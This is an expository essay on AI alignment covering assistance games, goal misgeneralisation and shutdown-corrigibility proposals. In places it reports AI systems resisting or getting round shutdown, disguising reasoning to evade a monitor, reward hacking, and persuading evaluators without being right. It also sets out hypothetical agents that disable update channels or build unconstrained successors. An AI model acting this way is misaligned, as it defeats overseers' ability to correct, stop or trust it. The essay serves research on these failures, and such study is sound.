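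Shah thinks assistance games are a very good framework, but he doesn't work on them, mainly because a trained neural network might not have the intended objective. In his view, deep learning is a search over programs, where each setting of the network's weights is a different program. Developers choose a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples, and adjust the weights to lower it. The program that this search finds is the intelligent thing, not the search itself. For the safety argument to apply, that program would have to hold several hypotheses about what people want and narrow them down by watching people. Developers can't write this in. They can only constrain what the program does on its training inputs, and many programs do the same thing on those inputs.

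For example, imagine developers training an assistant on thousands of simulated conversations in which the user says "wait" only when the assistant is about to do something she would dislike. At least three programs would do well:

- One estimates what she wants and treats "wait" as evidence that its estimate is wrong.
- One stops whenever the word "wait" appears.
- One does whatever raises its score, and stopping at "wait" has always raised it.

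All three programs stop every time in training, so they score the same. They differ when a real user says "wait" by mistake. The program that estimates her wishes carries on if it is confident enough, the one that reacts to the word stops, and the score-seeker's behaviour depends on whether it expects to be scored. Only the program that estimates her wishes solves the assistance game, though the one that reacts to the word would be easier to switch off.

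Shah would be excited about assistance games if advanced AI looked likely to come from explicit planning or search algorithms, because designers could then write the uncertainty into the planner. He once asked Ngo to sum up Ngo's disagreement with Russell as one about whether neural networks will lead to human-level AI, and Ngo replied that his criticisms don't depend on that. Shah's objection is compatible with the argument that deference ends, because that argument concerns an ideal uncertain agent and Shah doubts that training would produce anything like one.

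### What reward does to a network

Rewarding the right thing might not give a network the intended objective. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had worked for two summers at Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, reviewed *Human Compatible* and later added a warning to his review. He wrote that it treats reward functions as specifying goals, a misconception that can seriously damage people's understanding of how AI works. On his later view, reward shapes a network without becoming its goal, and in many cases acts like a learning rate for a single piece of training data.

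The simplest rule in reinforcement learning shows what he means. When a network takes action a in situation s and receives reward r, its weights w change by

Δw = η × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, the ∇ term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely, and η is the learning rate. The reward multiplies the size of the step, as η does, so a reward of 2 moves the weights twice as far as a reward of 1. But the rule does not require the network to represent r or to aim at it.

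This weakens the argument that scoring an assistant on the hidden preferences θ removes its reason to deceive. Such scoring will not strengthen deception that makes the simulated person worse off, but it doesn't give the assistant a belief about θ or the goal of satisfying it. Turner's "in many cases" also allows exceptions. For example, a system that designers program to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at predicted reward.

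### Networks that learned another goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a network keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the term and the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning to two 2022 papers, one by Langosco et al. and one by Shah et al.

In the best-known experiment, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, so a better objective would not have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from misspecification, where the goal is a poor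 proxy, as with the vacuum robot that dumped out its dirt.

Language models can fail in the same way. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model was trained on a biased set of questions whose right answer was always option A. The reward was correct on those questions, but the model learned to choose by position. Its reasoning also no longer matched its answers, which makes reading an assistant's reasoning a less reliable way to check it.

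The researchers set up these coincidences on purpose, so the experiments show that the failure can happen but not how common it is. An assistant trained on varied tasks would encounter fewer of them. But some would be hard to remove, because during training the assistant usually knows less about what people want than it eventually will, and somebody is always scoring it.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines misgeneralisation formally. An agent misgeneralises if its policies maximise the intended utility U on the training distribution (the range of situations it meets in training), but on new distributions maximise some other function Ũ and do very badly by U. The paper concludes that many training strategies carry this risk.

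One remedy is to train on situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses an adversary that chooses levels to maximise the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that runs to the end has high regret on a level with the coin in a new place, so the adversary favours such levels. This reduced the problem, but it depends on the adversary being able to produce the revealing situations. For an assistant, one such situation is being far more capable than the people trying to stop it, which developers can't safely stage with a real system.

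### Three levels of having the objective

A network could embody objective uncertainty at three levels.

| Level | What is true of the network | What this guarantees outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It asks, waits and stops where an uncertain assistant would | Nothing by itself |
| Belief | Its internal state encodes a probability distribution over what the user wants, and evidence changes it | Nothing about its actions, though developers may be able to read its doubts if the encoding still works |
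| Decision | That belief causes its choices, and it chooses what it expects to be best for the user | The same as for an ideal uncertain agent, if the belief and the decision rule both carry over |

The definition of the decision level has to include the clause about what is best for the user, because a con artist also acts on beliefs about what people want. Changing his beliefs about his victim would change his behaviour, but only to cheat her more effectively. To show that a network works at the decision level, researchers would have to change its belief about the user's goal and find that its actions changed in the user's favour.

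Even this would not solve the control problem. A network at the decision level could still have a bad model of humans or lose its uncertainty, like the ideal agents in the earlier arguments. Those arguments apply once developers have built the intended kind of agent.

### What researchers have found inside language models

There is now good evidence that language models can represent uncertainty about something hidden. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models long strings of letters from artificial processes with hidden states. They calculated the exact belief an ideal Bayesian observer would hold about those states after reading each string. A linear readout of the models' activations recovered this belief with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. When they overwrote the part of the activations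 that encoded the belief with an unrelated one, the models' predictions became much worse, so the models were using the belief, at least to predict the next letter.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a similar result for more realistic text. A trained model's internal belief was a noisier version of an ideal observer's.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot can stay under the supervision of a fallible human only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility function, and that designers must therefore abandon the deterministic predictions of standard neural networks. The results above indicate that a standard network can represent a probability distribution internally. But the paper calls for designers to build in the uncertainty, whereas researchers found this distribution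 afterwards. The hidden states of an artificial process are also much simpler than a person's goals.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models' beliefs about their users in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the people in real conversations, such as their education or whether they were seeking the truth, and compressed each model's beliefs into 128 numbers. Editing those numbers in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, flipped its answers about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random edit. Changing the intent a model attributed to the user also changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

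So a model's beliefs about a user can cause its decisions. But the edits also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time. The beliefs concerned what sort of person the user was more than what she wanted done, and the readout recovered the model's top answer but not how sure it was. Refusing someone who seems malicious is also different from deferring to someone whose wishes are unclear.

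Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, looked for a representation of doubt inside language models. They compared models' activations on ambiguous sentences with those on clear rewrites, and took the average difference as a direction for ambiguity. Shifting activations in this direction made models more inclined to judge a sentence ambiguous, especially when it was, but the effect was weak. The shift could also create doubt where there was little reason for it, as when one model judged the phrase "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous.

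Language models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, they typically did so over 95% of the time, and even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie attribute this to training that rewards answers people find useful.

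These models are now old, and later ones ask more clarifying questions. GPT-5 asked by far the most of the models compared in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026). The three models tested for a link between uncertainty and asking all asked more often when their stated beliefs about what the user meant were more spread out, but the effect was too weak to make them ask reliably.

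Experiments on strategic games suggest that some of the problem is turning beliefs into choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) trained probes to read three open-weight models' internal beliefs about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy. These beliefs were mostly more accurate than the ones the models stated when asked, and acting optimally on them would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

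In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), extra reasoning reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choices about what to sample by only 3.0. An assistant that asks questions is choosing what to sample, so extra reasoning helped less with the skill that assistance games need.

None of these experiments shows a model that defers because it has a well-calibrated distribution over a user's goals. They make it plausible that a model could have such a distribution, and they show some of the decision-making that deference would require, but in settings that differ from assistance.

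### Four ways to build an uncertain assistant

The first option is an explicit planner with learned parts. In *AssistanceZero*, a neural network predicts the person's goal and next actions, and a search that the designers wrote uses these predictions to choose a move. This comes closest to the decision level by design, since the designers know what the search maximises and can read the predictions it uses.

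But the network learned its predictions from simulated people whose goals the designers knew, and those predictions may fail in new situations. Turner's review raised the related difficulty that designers have to pick out the person whose preferences matter inside a model of the world that the AI has not yet formed. If they pick out something slightly different, the AI will work out that thing's preferences instead of the person's. Developers may also be tempted to save computation by removing the planner, which is the part they wrote, because the Minecraft assistant did as well when its network chose moves without the search.

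Another option is to wrap an ordinary program around a language model. The program prompts the model for a list of goals the user might have and how well each explains what she has said. It turns the answers into probabilities, then calculates whether to act or ask her a question. Suppose Alice requests "somewhere nice on Friday", and the program calculates a 60% chance that she wants a restaurant and a 40% chance that she wants a hotel. A correct booking is worth 10, a wrong one −10, and asking first loses 1. Booking the restaurant is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and asking first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the program asks.

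The rule for asking is ordinary code and does not change in unfamiliar situations, but it depends on the model's probabilities. The program stops asking when the model's confidence passes 95%. If the model's confidence were 97% when the true probability was 60%, the program would book the restaurant, leaving Alice 7 worse off on average than if it had asked. The language model is also the capable part of this system. If it had a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal through the candidate goals and probabilities it supplied, and the program could not detect this.

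Developers can instead train the whole network in simulated assistance games, with no separate planner. The training score then directly measures only the network's behaviour. The hope is that weighing the user's wishes is the easiest way to do well across many different hidden goals, so training will produce a network that does this. Varied training makes this hope more reasonable, but nobody knows how to confirm it from the training score.

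Ordinary RLHF also checks behaviour, but against a rater's opinion. *AssistanceZero* argues that because RLHF usually optimises single replies for high ratings, it discourages models from asking questions or hedging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but did not make them right more often. Still, Holmov and colleagues found beliefs about users in ready-made, instruction-tuned models that had not been trained in assistance games. A model trained with RLHF may therefore have useful beliefs about the user, but developers have less reason to expect those beliefs to govern what it does.

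### Training language models on hidden tasks

*Assistance with large language models*, an early attempt to apply the framework to language models, gave the AI a chance to ask a clarifying question before it answered. *AssistanceZero* proposes a fuller recipe in its conclusion:

1. Developers collect descriptions of tasks that people might want done. Each description plays the part of θ, and the assistant never sees it.
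2. A language model plays a user who knows the task, possibly after further training on real conversations.
3. The assistant and the simulated user talk until the user ends the conversation.
4. Another language model, which knows the task, judges whether the assistant completed it. Its verdict is the reward.

The judge's verdict replaces the hidden reward of an assistance game, so the assistant has much the same reasons to ask questions and not to fool the user. For a coding assistant, the task could be a set of tests that a program must pass, some of which are hidden from the user.

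Researchers have since tried much of this recipe. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start from a detailed description of an image, remove some of the details and write a short request from the rest. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, then writes its own description. The judge checks whether it includes each hidden detail, and the reward is the share recovered, weighted by importance. If the hidden details have weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and the assistant recovers the first and last, its reward is 1.1 / 1.6, or about 0.69.

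The training carried over to people in a preregistered study with 76 participants, where the trained assistant helped them match reference images more closely than the untrained one did and asked fewer questions. This is good evidence that the training improved the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't show what the assistant learned. It may have learned to estimate how useful each answer would be, or it may have learned which kinds of detail usually matter in pictures.

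The recipe's judge knows the task but may not be able to tell whether the work is good, and a capable assistant could learn to produce faults that an equally capable judge misses. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, note that an assistant can overfit to a particular judge's biases, so they used different judges for their benchmark tests. The judge also scores only what the task description contains. A user who asks for a cheap flight rarely adds that the assistant should not lie to the airline, and if the description omits this too, training will not penalise the lie.

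The simulated user is another weak point. Suh and colleagues gave their judges the user's hidden intent and varied only the simulator used in training. In tests with 283 real participants, an assistant trained against a model told to role-play a user did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons, while one trained against a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58%. A more realistic simulator would not fix everything. If every simulated user has a definite task and answers questions about it, the assistant never meets a user who is still deciding what she wants. Training also doesn't test how the assistant responds to shutdown if no simulated user tries to shut it down.

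Developers will also be tempted to simplify the training method. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that small assistants did better, with much less computation, when the simulated user supplied the reward than when an outside judge did. But an assistant rewarded by the user's reaction can again gain by misleading the user, the problem the informed judge was meant to solve. *AssistanceZero* warns of a similar problem in a footnote. Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves made training slightly more effective, but could give the assistant an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it could act instead.

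### Whether every method has this problem

Defenders of assistance games can reply that every alignment method faces Shah's problem. Developers who want a network to be honest, to obey or to follow written principles also choose among programs by how they behave in training, where an honest program can look the same as one that is honest only when someone might check. Shah says that anyone who tries to solve this for assistance games ends up with many of the research directions that others in alignment already pursue.

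One such direction is auditing. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then practised finding it. When the model played both sides of a conversation, the simulated user sometimes revealed information that the assistant would not. If such methods became reliable, they would help developers check an assistant that is uncertain about its objective as much as an obedient one.

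The reply works as a defence against rival approaches, because Shah's problem gives no reason to prefer RLHF. But the strong reading of "solve" still lacks support for trained networks. The off-switch theorem assumes the agent has a particular objective, and developers would need to establish that a trained network has it.

Shah compares CIRL to the rocket equation, which would be worth getting excited about even if most of the work of reaching the Moon remained. Ngo thinks the equation contributed far more to reaching the Moon than CIRL does to alignment, and puts CIRL's share of the conceptual work below 5%, and probably below 1%. Another participant thought CIRL hardly reduces the problem. Shah asked which other approach solves more than 1% of it, and offered to argue against any that was named.

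Approaches can still differ in how easily developers can check what training has produced. Developers can test whether an assistant stops when told to by telling it to stop in as many situations as possible. Testing whether its uncertainty about a person's wishes is well calibrated is harder, because the tester has to know what the person wants, and nobody knows that in the cases that matter most for control.

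## Ways to get deference without uncertainty about objectives

Calibrated uncertainty about objectives is hard to train and test, so it matters whether an AI needs any uncertainty to defer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that it does if the person in charge sometimes makes mistakes. Other researchers have designed agents that would accept shutdown even if they were certain of their objectives.

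### Why a certain robot has no reason to ask

In this version of the off-switch game, Alice first sends Rob a record of choices she has made between pairs of options. Rob uses it to estimate what she wants, then acts, does nothing or leaves the decision to her. Alice usually picks the option she prefers, but the closer two options are in value, the more often she picks the wrong one.

The robot whose overseer judged correctly nine times in ten stopped asking once it was more than 90% sure. In the extreme case, Rob is certain that a hotel is worth 10 to Alice. Booking it is then worth 10 and asking only 9, because Rob can't learn anything from her answer and she might refuse by mistake.

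This robot will therefore ask the person only if it is uncertain enough about what they want. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. When the robot kept only its best estimate of what the person wanted, it never deferred. When it kept a probability distribution over what the person might want, even a rough one, it sometimes deferred. The simulations confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real systems, because the researchers programmed the robot to make exactly this calculation.

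Alice can look unreliable even when she chooses carefully. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by the same three researchers, considers a person who cares about two things, such as price and comfort, and has no settled preference between a cheap hotel and a comfortable one. Developers who collect preference data usually make people pick one anyway. Alice might pick the cheap hotel today and the comfortable one tomorrow, and Rob would read the reversal as a mistake. The paper recommends letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

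The necessity result assumes that Rob maximises Alice's expected utility and nothing else, so her veto is worth only what it reveals about that utility. If Rob also gave 2 points to leaving the decision with her, asking would be worth 11 and booking 10, so Rob would ask despite being certain. Benavoli and colleagues also treat a robot that does not defer as one that disables its off switch, but Rob could book without asking and still leave Alice able to cancel. Their proof covers only agents that value human control purely as a source of information, so it doesn't show that every agent that defers must be uncertain about its objective.

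*The Veto Variable* has a similar limit. Its argument that any goal gives an agent a reason to weaken human override applies only to agents that have settled goals and are confident in their own competence. An agent that knew exactly what Alice wanted might still value her veto if it thought it could make mistakes while carrying out her wishes. The argument also assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes, an assumption Elliott Thornley drops.

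### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proved that, under fairly standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent that can influence its own shutdown button will reliably act to stop anyone pressing it if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the opposite. He also argues that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

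Thornley's remedy is an agent with incomplete preferences, which has a preference between two possible histories only if they are the same length. It prefers collecting two coins in five steps to collecting one coin in five steps, but has no preference between any five-step history and any two-step history. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer history if it came with an extra penny. Thornley's agent would still have no preference, so it would have no reason to give anything up for more time.

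In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. The reward encouraged the agents to choose each available history length equally often, and to collect as many coins as they could within the length they chose. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

The objection is that these agents give up a lot of useful work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that adds three steps and collect two coins. An ordinary agent presses the button every time. Thornley's agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins, yet it gets the top score for usefulness, because the measure compares its result with the best possible one for each game length. If the longer game offered 100 coins, it would still press the button only half the time and average 50.5. *Revisiting the shutdown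 problem* compares this to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid his taxes.

Hudson (2026) argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that these agents have a different problem. They treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. An agent that plans separately for each history length will plan for a long history even when that history could occur only if the command failed. It may therefore prepare to keep operating after shutdown.

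### Putting shutdown above the task

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposes ranking an agent's objectives so that deference comes before the task. In their later paper, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon use a simple version to show why a ranking works better than a bonus for obeying. Suppose each task is worth up to 10 and obeying a shutdown instruction earns 25. The bonus outweighs two tasks but not three, which can be worth 30. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks. An infinite bonus makes the agent useless because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so it can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

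A ranked agent compares its options on obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. The researchers prove that it will never block a requested shutdown or cause an unrequested one, and that its preferences about the task don't depend on the instruction. It can shut down even when it is certain about everything, and learning more about people doesn't weaken its obedience, because no gain on the task can outweigh the instruction.

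They would have designers write the top rank by hand. An agent could learn it from people's choices, but if the data left out whether the person had asked for shutdown, the agent would learn whichever choice was more common and either always resist shutdown or always seek it.

A strict ranking also gives enormous weight to tiny risks. With "do not kill" ranked above "fetch coffee", a robot might refuse to drive to the shop, because any drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. The researchers reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than a moral rule and that people can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having pilots ready to take over from the autopilot. But a robot may be slightly unsure whether it has heard an instruction. If checking the switch again made obedience a billionth more likely, a robot that ranked obedience first would keep checking and never fetch the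 coffee. Their model also assumes that Alice gives her instruction before the robot acts, so their proof doesn't cover a robot that talks her out of giving it.

How to build such a ranking into a real system is still an open question, though developers can try stating it in a model's instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%.

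These results from 2025 models suggest that a stated priority can work. But most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which models are meant to rank above a user's. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, and separately by giving the reason for the shutdown. So the models may have been obeying a ranking, or they may have better understood what the user wanted.

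### Rewriting the goal so that the agent accepts changes

Hudson converts almost any goal into one that gives the agent no reason to resist changes sent through an approved channel. In Hudson's example, an agent wants to reach a target, but the direct path crosses a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere blocks such requests. With its original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request to shut down. If its designers forbid refusal, it goes to the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it walks back and forth to trigger more requests.

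Hudson's method has three steps:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse any update, so it has no reason to spend effort blocking updates in other ways.
2. Its reward for each action becomes its own prediction of how well it would do under the original goal if it refused updates. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses, and it does not care about later rewards.
3. It gets a small bonus for choosing to accept.

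To put numbers on the example, let the target be worth 10, the detour to the button cost 1, and the chance of a shutdown request on the tile be 40%. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent's options are:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
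| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and shuts down if someone asks. It earns the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include its own preservation, and that the new agent does as well as the original until somebody sends an update. The proof assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds. Hudson reports that the method produced the intended behaviour in grid worlds. When applied through prompts alone, it sharply reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

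The agent no longer has any reason to care whether the update channel works, because its reward is calculated as if it could refuse updates without penalty. As Hudson points out, if disabling the channel carries no penalty either, the agent does as well by disabling it as by behaving as intended, so developers must add at least a small penalty. If the quickest way to reach its target required cutting the cable that carried update requests, the agent would cut it.

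### Asking for obedience only in a catastrophe

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that, to address arguments about existential risk, an AI only needs to accept shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and that it may encourage people to shut it down. The paper also changes Thornley's model by letting a person request shutdown before the agent decides what to do about the button. An agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running can take the request as a sign that something terrible is about to happen.

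This is the same mechanism as in the off-switch game, but it needs much less doubt. The AI in the Arbital example had to see a 16% chance that the right objective was missing from its list, because it valued the resulting harm at −100. If it valued a catastrophe at −1,000,000, a chance of about 0.003% would be enough. An AI could be almost fully updated and still shut down if it kept a little doubt about the worst outcomes and the shutdown request increased that doubt.

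The drawback is that anyone who can make a credible-sounding request could stop such an AI, and repeated false alarms would make it much less useful. The AI must also consider the catastrophe possible and regard it as terrible. The paper's answer is that anyone who expects AIs to ignore an urgent warning should defend the assumption that they would be so badly confused or indifferent to people. That is a fair demand of arguments that predict catastrophe, but a safeguard should still work if the AI turns out to be confused.

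### Doubt about the world instead of about people

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), the agent is uncertain about how the world works and what rewards it will bring, but the model does not include what people want. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. After long experience of good rewards, the agent believes it has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying something new.

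The agent hands control to a mentor, which may be a person or a trusted AI system, when its predicted value falls to −1 or below. If L, the loss from permanent disaster, is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of disaster is enough, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 is about −1. If L is 10, it takes a chance of about 18%. The agent also lets a mentor take over at random times, less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

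Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause any event that a short program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L required.

This partly answers the argument that deference ends once the AI has learned enough. The prior includes every environment a computer could simulate, so the agent always assigns some chance of disaster to an event that has never happened, however much it has learned about familiar events. But the agent does not choose to defer, because the designers program the handover, and the part of the agent that pursues reward plans as if the handover would never happen. The agent's own forecast also triggers the handover, whereas in the off-switch game the robot stops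 because a person objects.

The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. It avoids good new strategies along with bad ones, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors could not. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

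### Combining deference with learning

An agent that accepts every shutdown can still pursue a bad goal until somebody stops it. Suppose Alice's assistant makes 1,000 decisions a day, 50 of which she would dislike, and she has time to check ten. If she picks them at random, she will find a bad one about every other day. If the assistant knows which decisions it is unsure about, it can bring her those. The best answer that defenders of assistance games have to the rival designs is that obedience helps only once a person knows what to object to, and an assistant that is learning what she wants can help her find out. Hudson concedes part of this. The transformation does not itself make an agent keep people well enough informed to know when to ask for shutdown, or ensure that shutting down does no harm. Both have to come from the original goal.

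The ranked design leaves room for this kind of learning. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon put shutdown in the top rank and preferences learned under uncertainty in the rank below. The assistant would ask Alice about hotels because it was unsure what she wanted, but it would shut down because she told it to, even if it had become sure of her preferences. They argue that safe AI needs both, along with a way to represent options that people cannot compare.

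Developers could also apply Hudson's method to an assistant that is learning what Alice wants, if they could treat its learning rule as part of its goal. The assistant that managed her evenings resisted the developers' correction because it expected 95 points from keeping its rule. After Hudson's change, it would earn those 95 points whether or not it accepted the correction, plus a bonus for accepting. This would remove its incentive to protect a faulty prior, which uncertainty alone does not do.

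Each combination still has a part that the AI does not learn and that people must get right themselves, either the top rank or the rules for the update channel. Both are fixed objectives of the kind Russell wants to avoid, but they are far shorter than a description of everything people want, and easier to test.

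## How realistic the model of the human must be

An assistant with a rule that makes it accept shutdown still has to infer Alice's preferences from her behavior, using a model of the human. Designs that combine obedience with learning therefore need such a model as much as Russell's does.

The usual choice is the exponential model described earlier, known as the Boltzmann model because it borrows its formula from the physics of gases:

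πᴴ(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q is the total reward that a person with preferences θ can expect if she takes action a in state s and then does as well as she can, and β is the rationality parameter. Suppose Alice is choosing between a comfortable hotel and a cheap one. Rob thinks she is equally likely to care most about comfort, which makes the hotels worth 2 and 1 to her, or about price, which makes them worth 1 and 2. With β = 1, someone who prefers comfort picks the comfortable hotel with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and someone who prefers a low price picks it 27% of the time. If Alice picks the comfortable hotel, Rob's belief that she prefers comfort rises from 50% to 73% by Bayes' rule. With β = 3, the same choice would raise it to 95%.

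If Alice's real β is 1, she picks the hotel she likes less about one time in four. A robot that assumes β = 3 will be 95% sure of the wrong preference after one such mistake, which is enough for the booking program in the earlier example to stop asking her.

### Errors the model can absorb

Over many observations, a wrong β does much less harm. Rob would see Alice choose comfort about 73% of the time. If it assumed β = 3, it would conclude that the hotels differ by a third of a point instead of a whole point, but it would still rank them correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2023) proves this in general. It also covers cases where the Boltzmann model is wrong about how people make mistakes. It proves that as long as a person takes every action sometimes and her best actions most often, a robot using the model infers a reward function that recommends the same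 behaviour as her real one in the environment where it watched her.

The paper finds two kinds of error that can make a robot using the Boltzmann model infer the wrong preferences, and shows that most reasonable alternatives have the same weakness. One is an error about how much people discount the future, and the other is an error about what their actions lead to. As an example of the first, suppose a dinner tonight is worth 10 to Alice and a holiday next year is worth 12, but she takes 20% off anything a year away. The holiday counts for 9.6, so she chooses the dinner. A robot that assumes she does not discount will conclude that she likes the dinner more. Critics and defenders disagree about whether a slightly wrong discount rate produces slightly wrong preferences or badly wrong ones. The paper does not settle this, because its test counts any wrong ranking as a failure.

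People don't discount at a steady rate either. Many weigh a cost today far more heavily than the same cost next week, which is called hyperbolic discounting. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans simulated an Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and puts it off until the last day. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. After six days, an algorithm that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise assigned a high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second algorithm, which included the possibility that she was a hyperbolic discounter, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

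Mistakes about what a person knows have similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a model that assumes she knew its opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Designers also cannot rely on predictive accuracy to choose the right model. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. The theory that she enjoys boring work predicts her behavior on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that has her goal right but gets a few details of her plan wrong may score lower. They accept that the right theory ought to make finer predictions, such as how she goes about the work. But they point out that language models that treated text as a simple chain of words had predicted it better than models based on grammar, which most linguists would have thought closer to the truth.

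### Why more data cannot separate wishes from mistakes

Designers could add human biases to the model one by one, but they first have to decide what counts as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to decide this. Like Christiano in the easy goal inference problem, they assume the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. They split this behaviour, π, into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and contains all her irrationality. The AI has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

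Every reward function belongs to such a pair. For any R, there is a planner that produces Alice's behaviour whatever she wants, and this planner fits R perfectly. Her evenings on social media are therefore compatible with at least three accounts of her:

- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she always chooses the worst option by her own lights.
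- She wants nothing, and scrolls anyway.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and shows that preferring simpler pairs doesn't help. All three accounts above are about as short as any that fit, because a program can build each of them from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. A sensible account can also be reversed. If p and R describe Alice as most people would, with ordinary wishes and ordinary weaknesses, then putting a minus sign in front of both describes an Alice who wants the opposite of everything but plans so badly that she behaves in exactly the same way. The two accounts are almost the same length.

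Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account has the shortest program.

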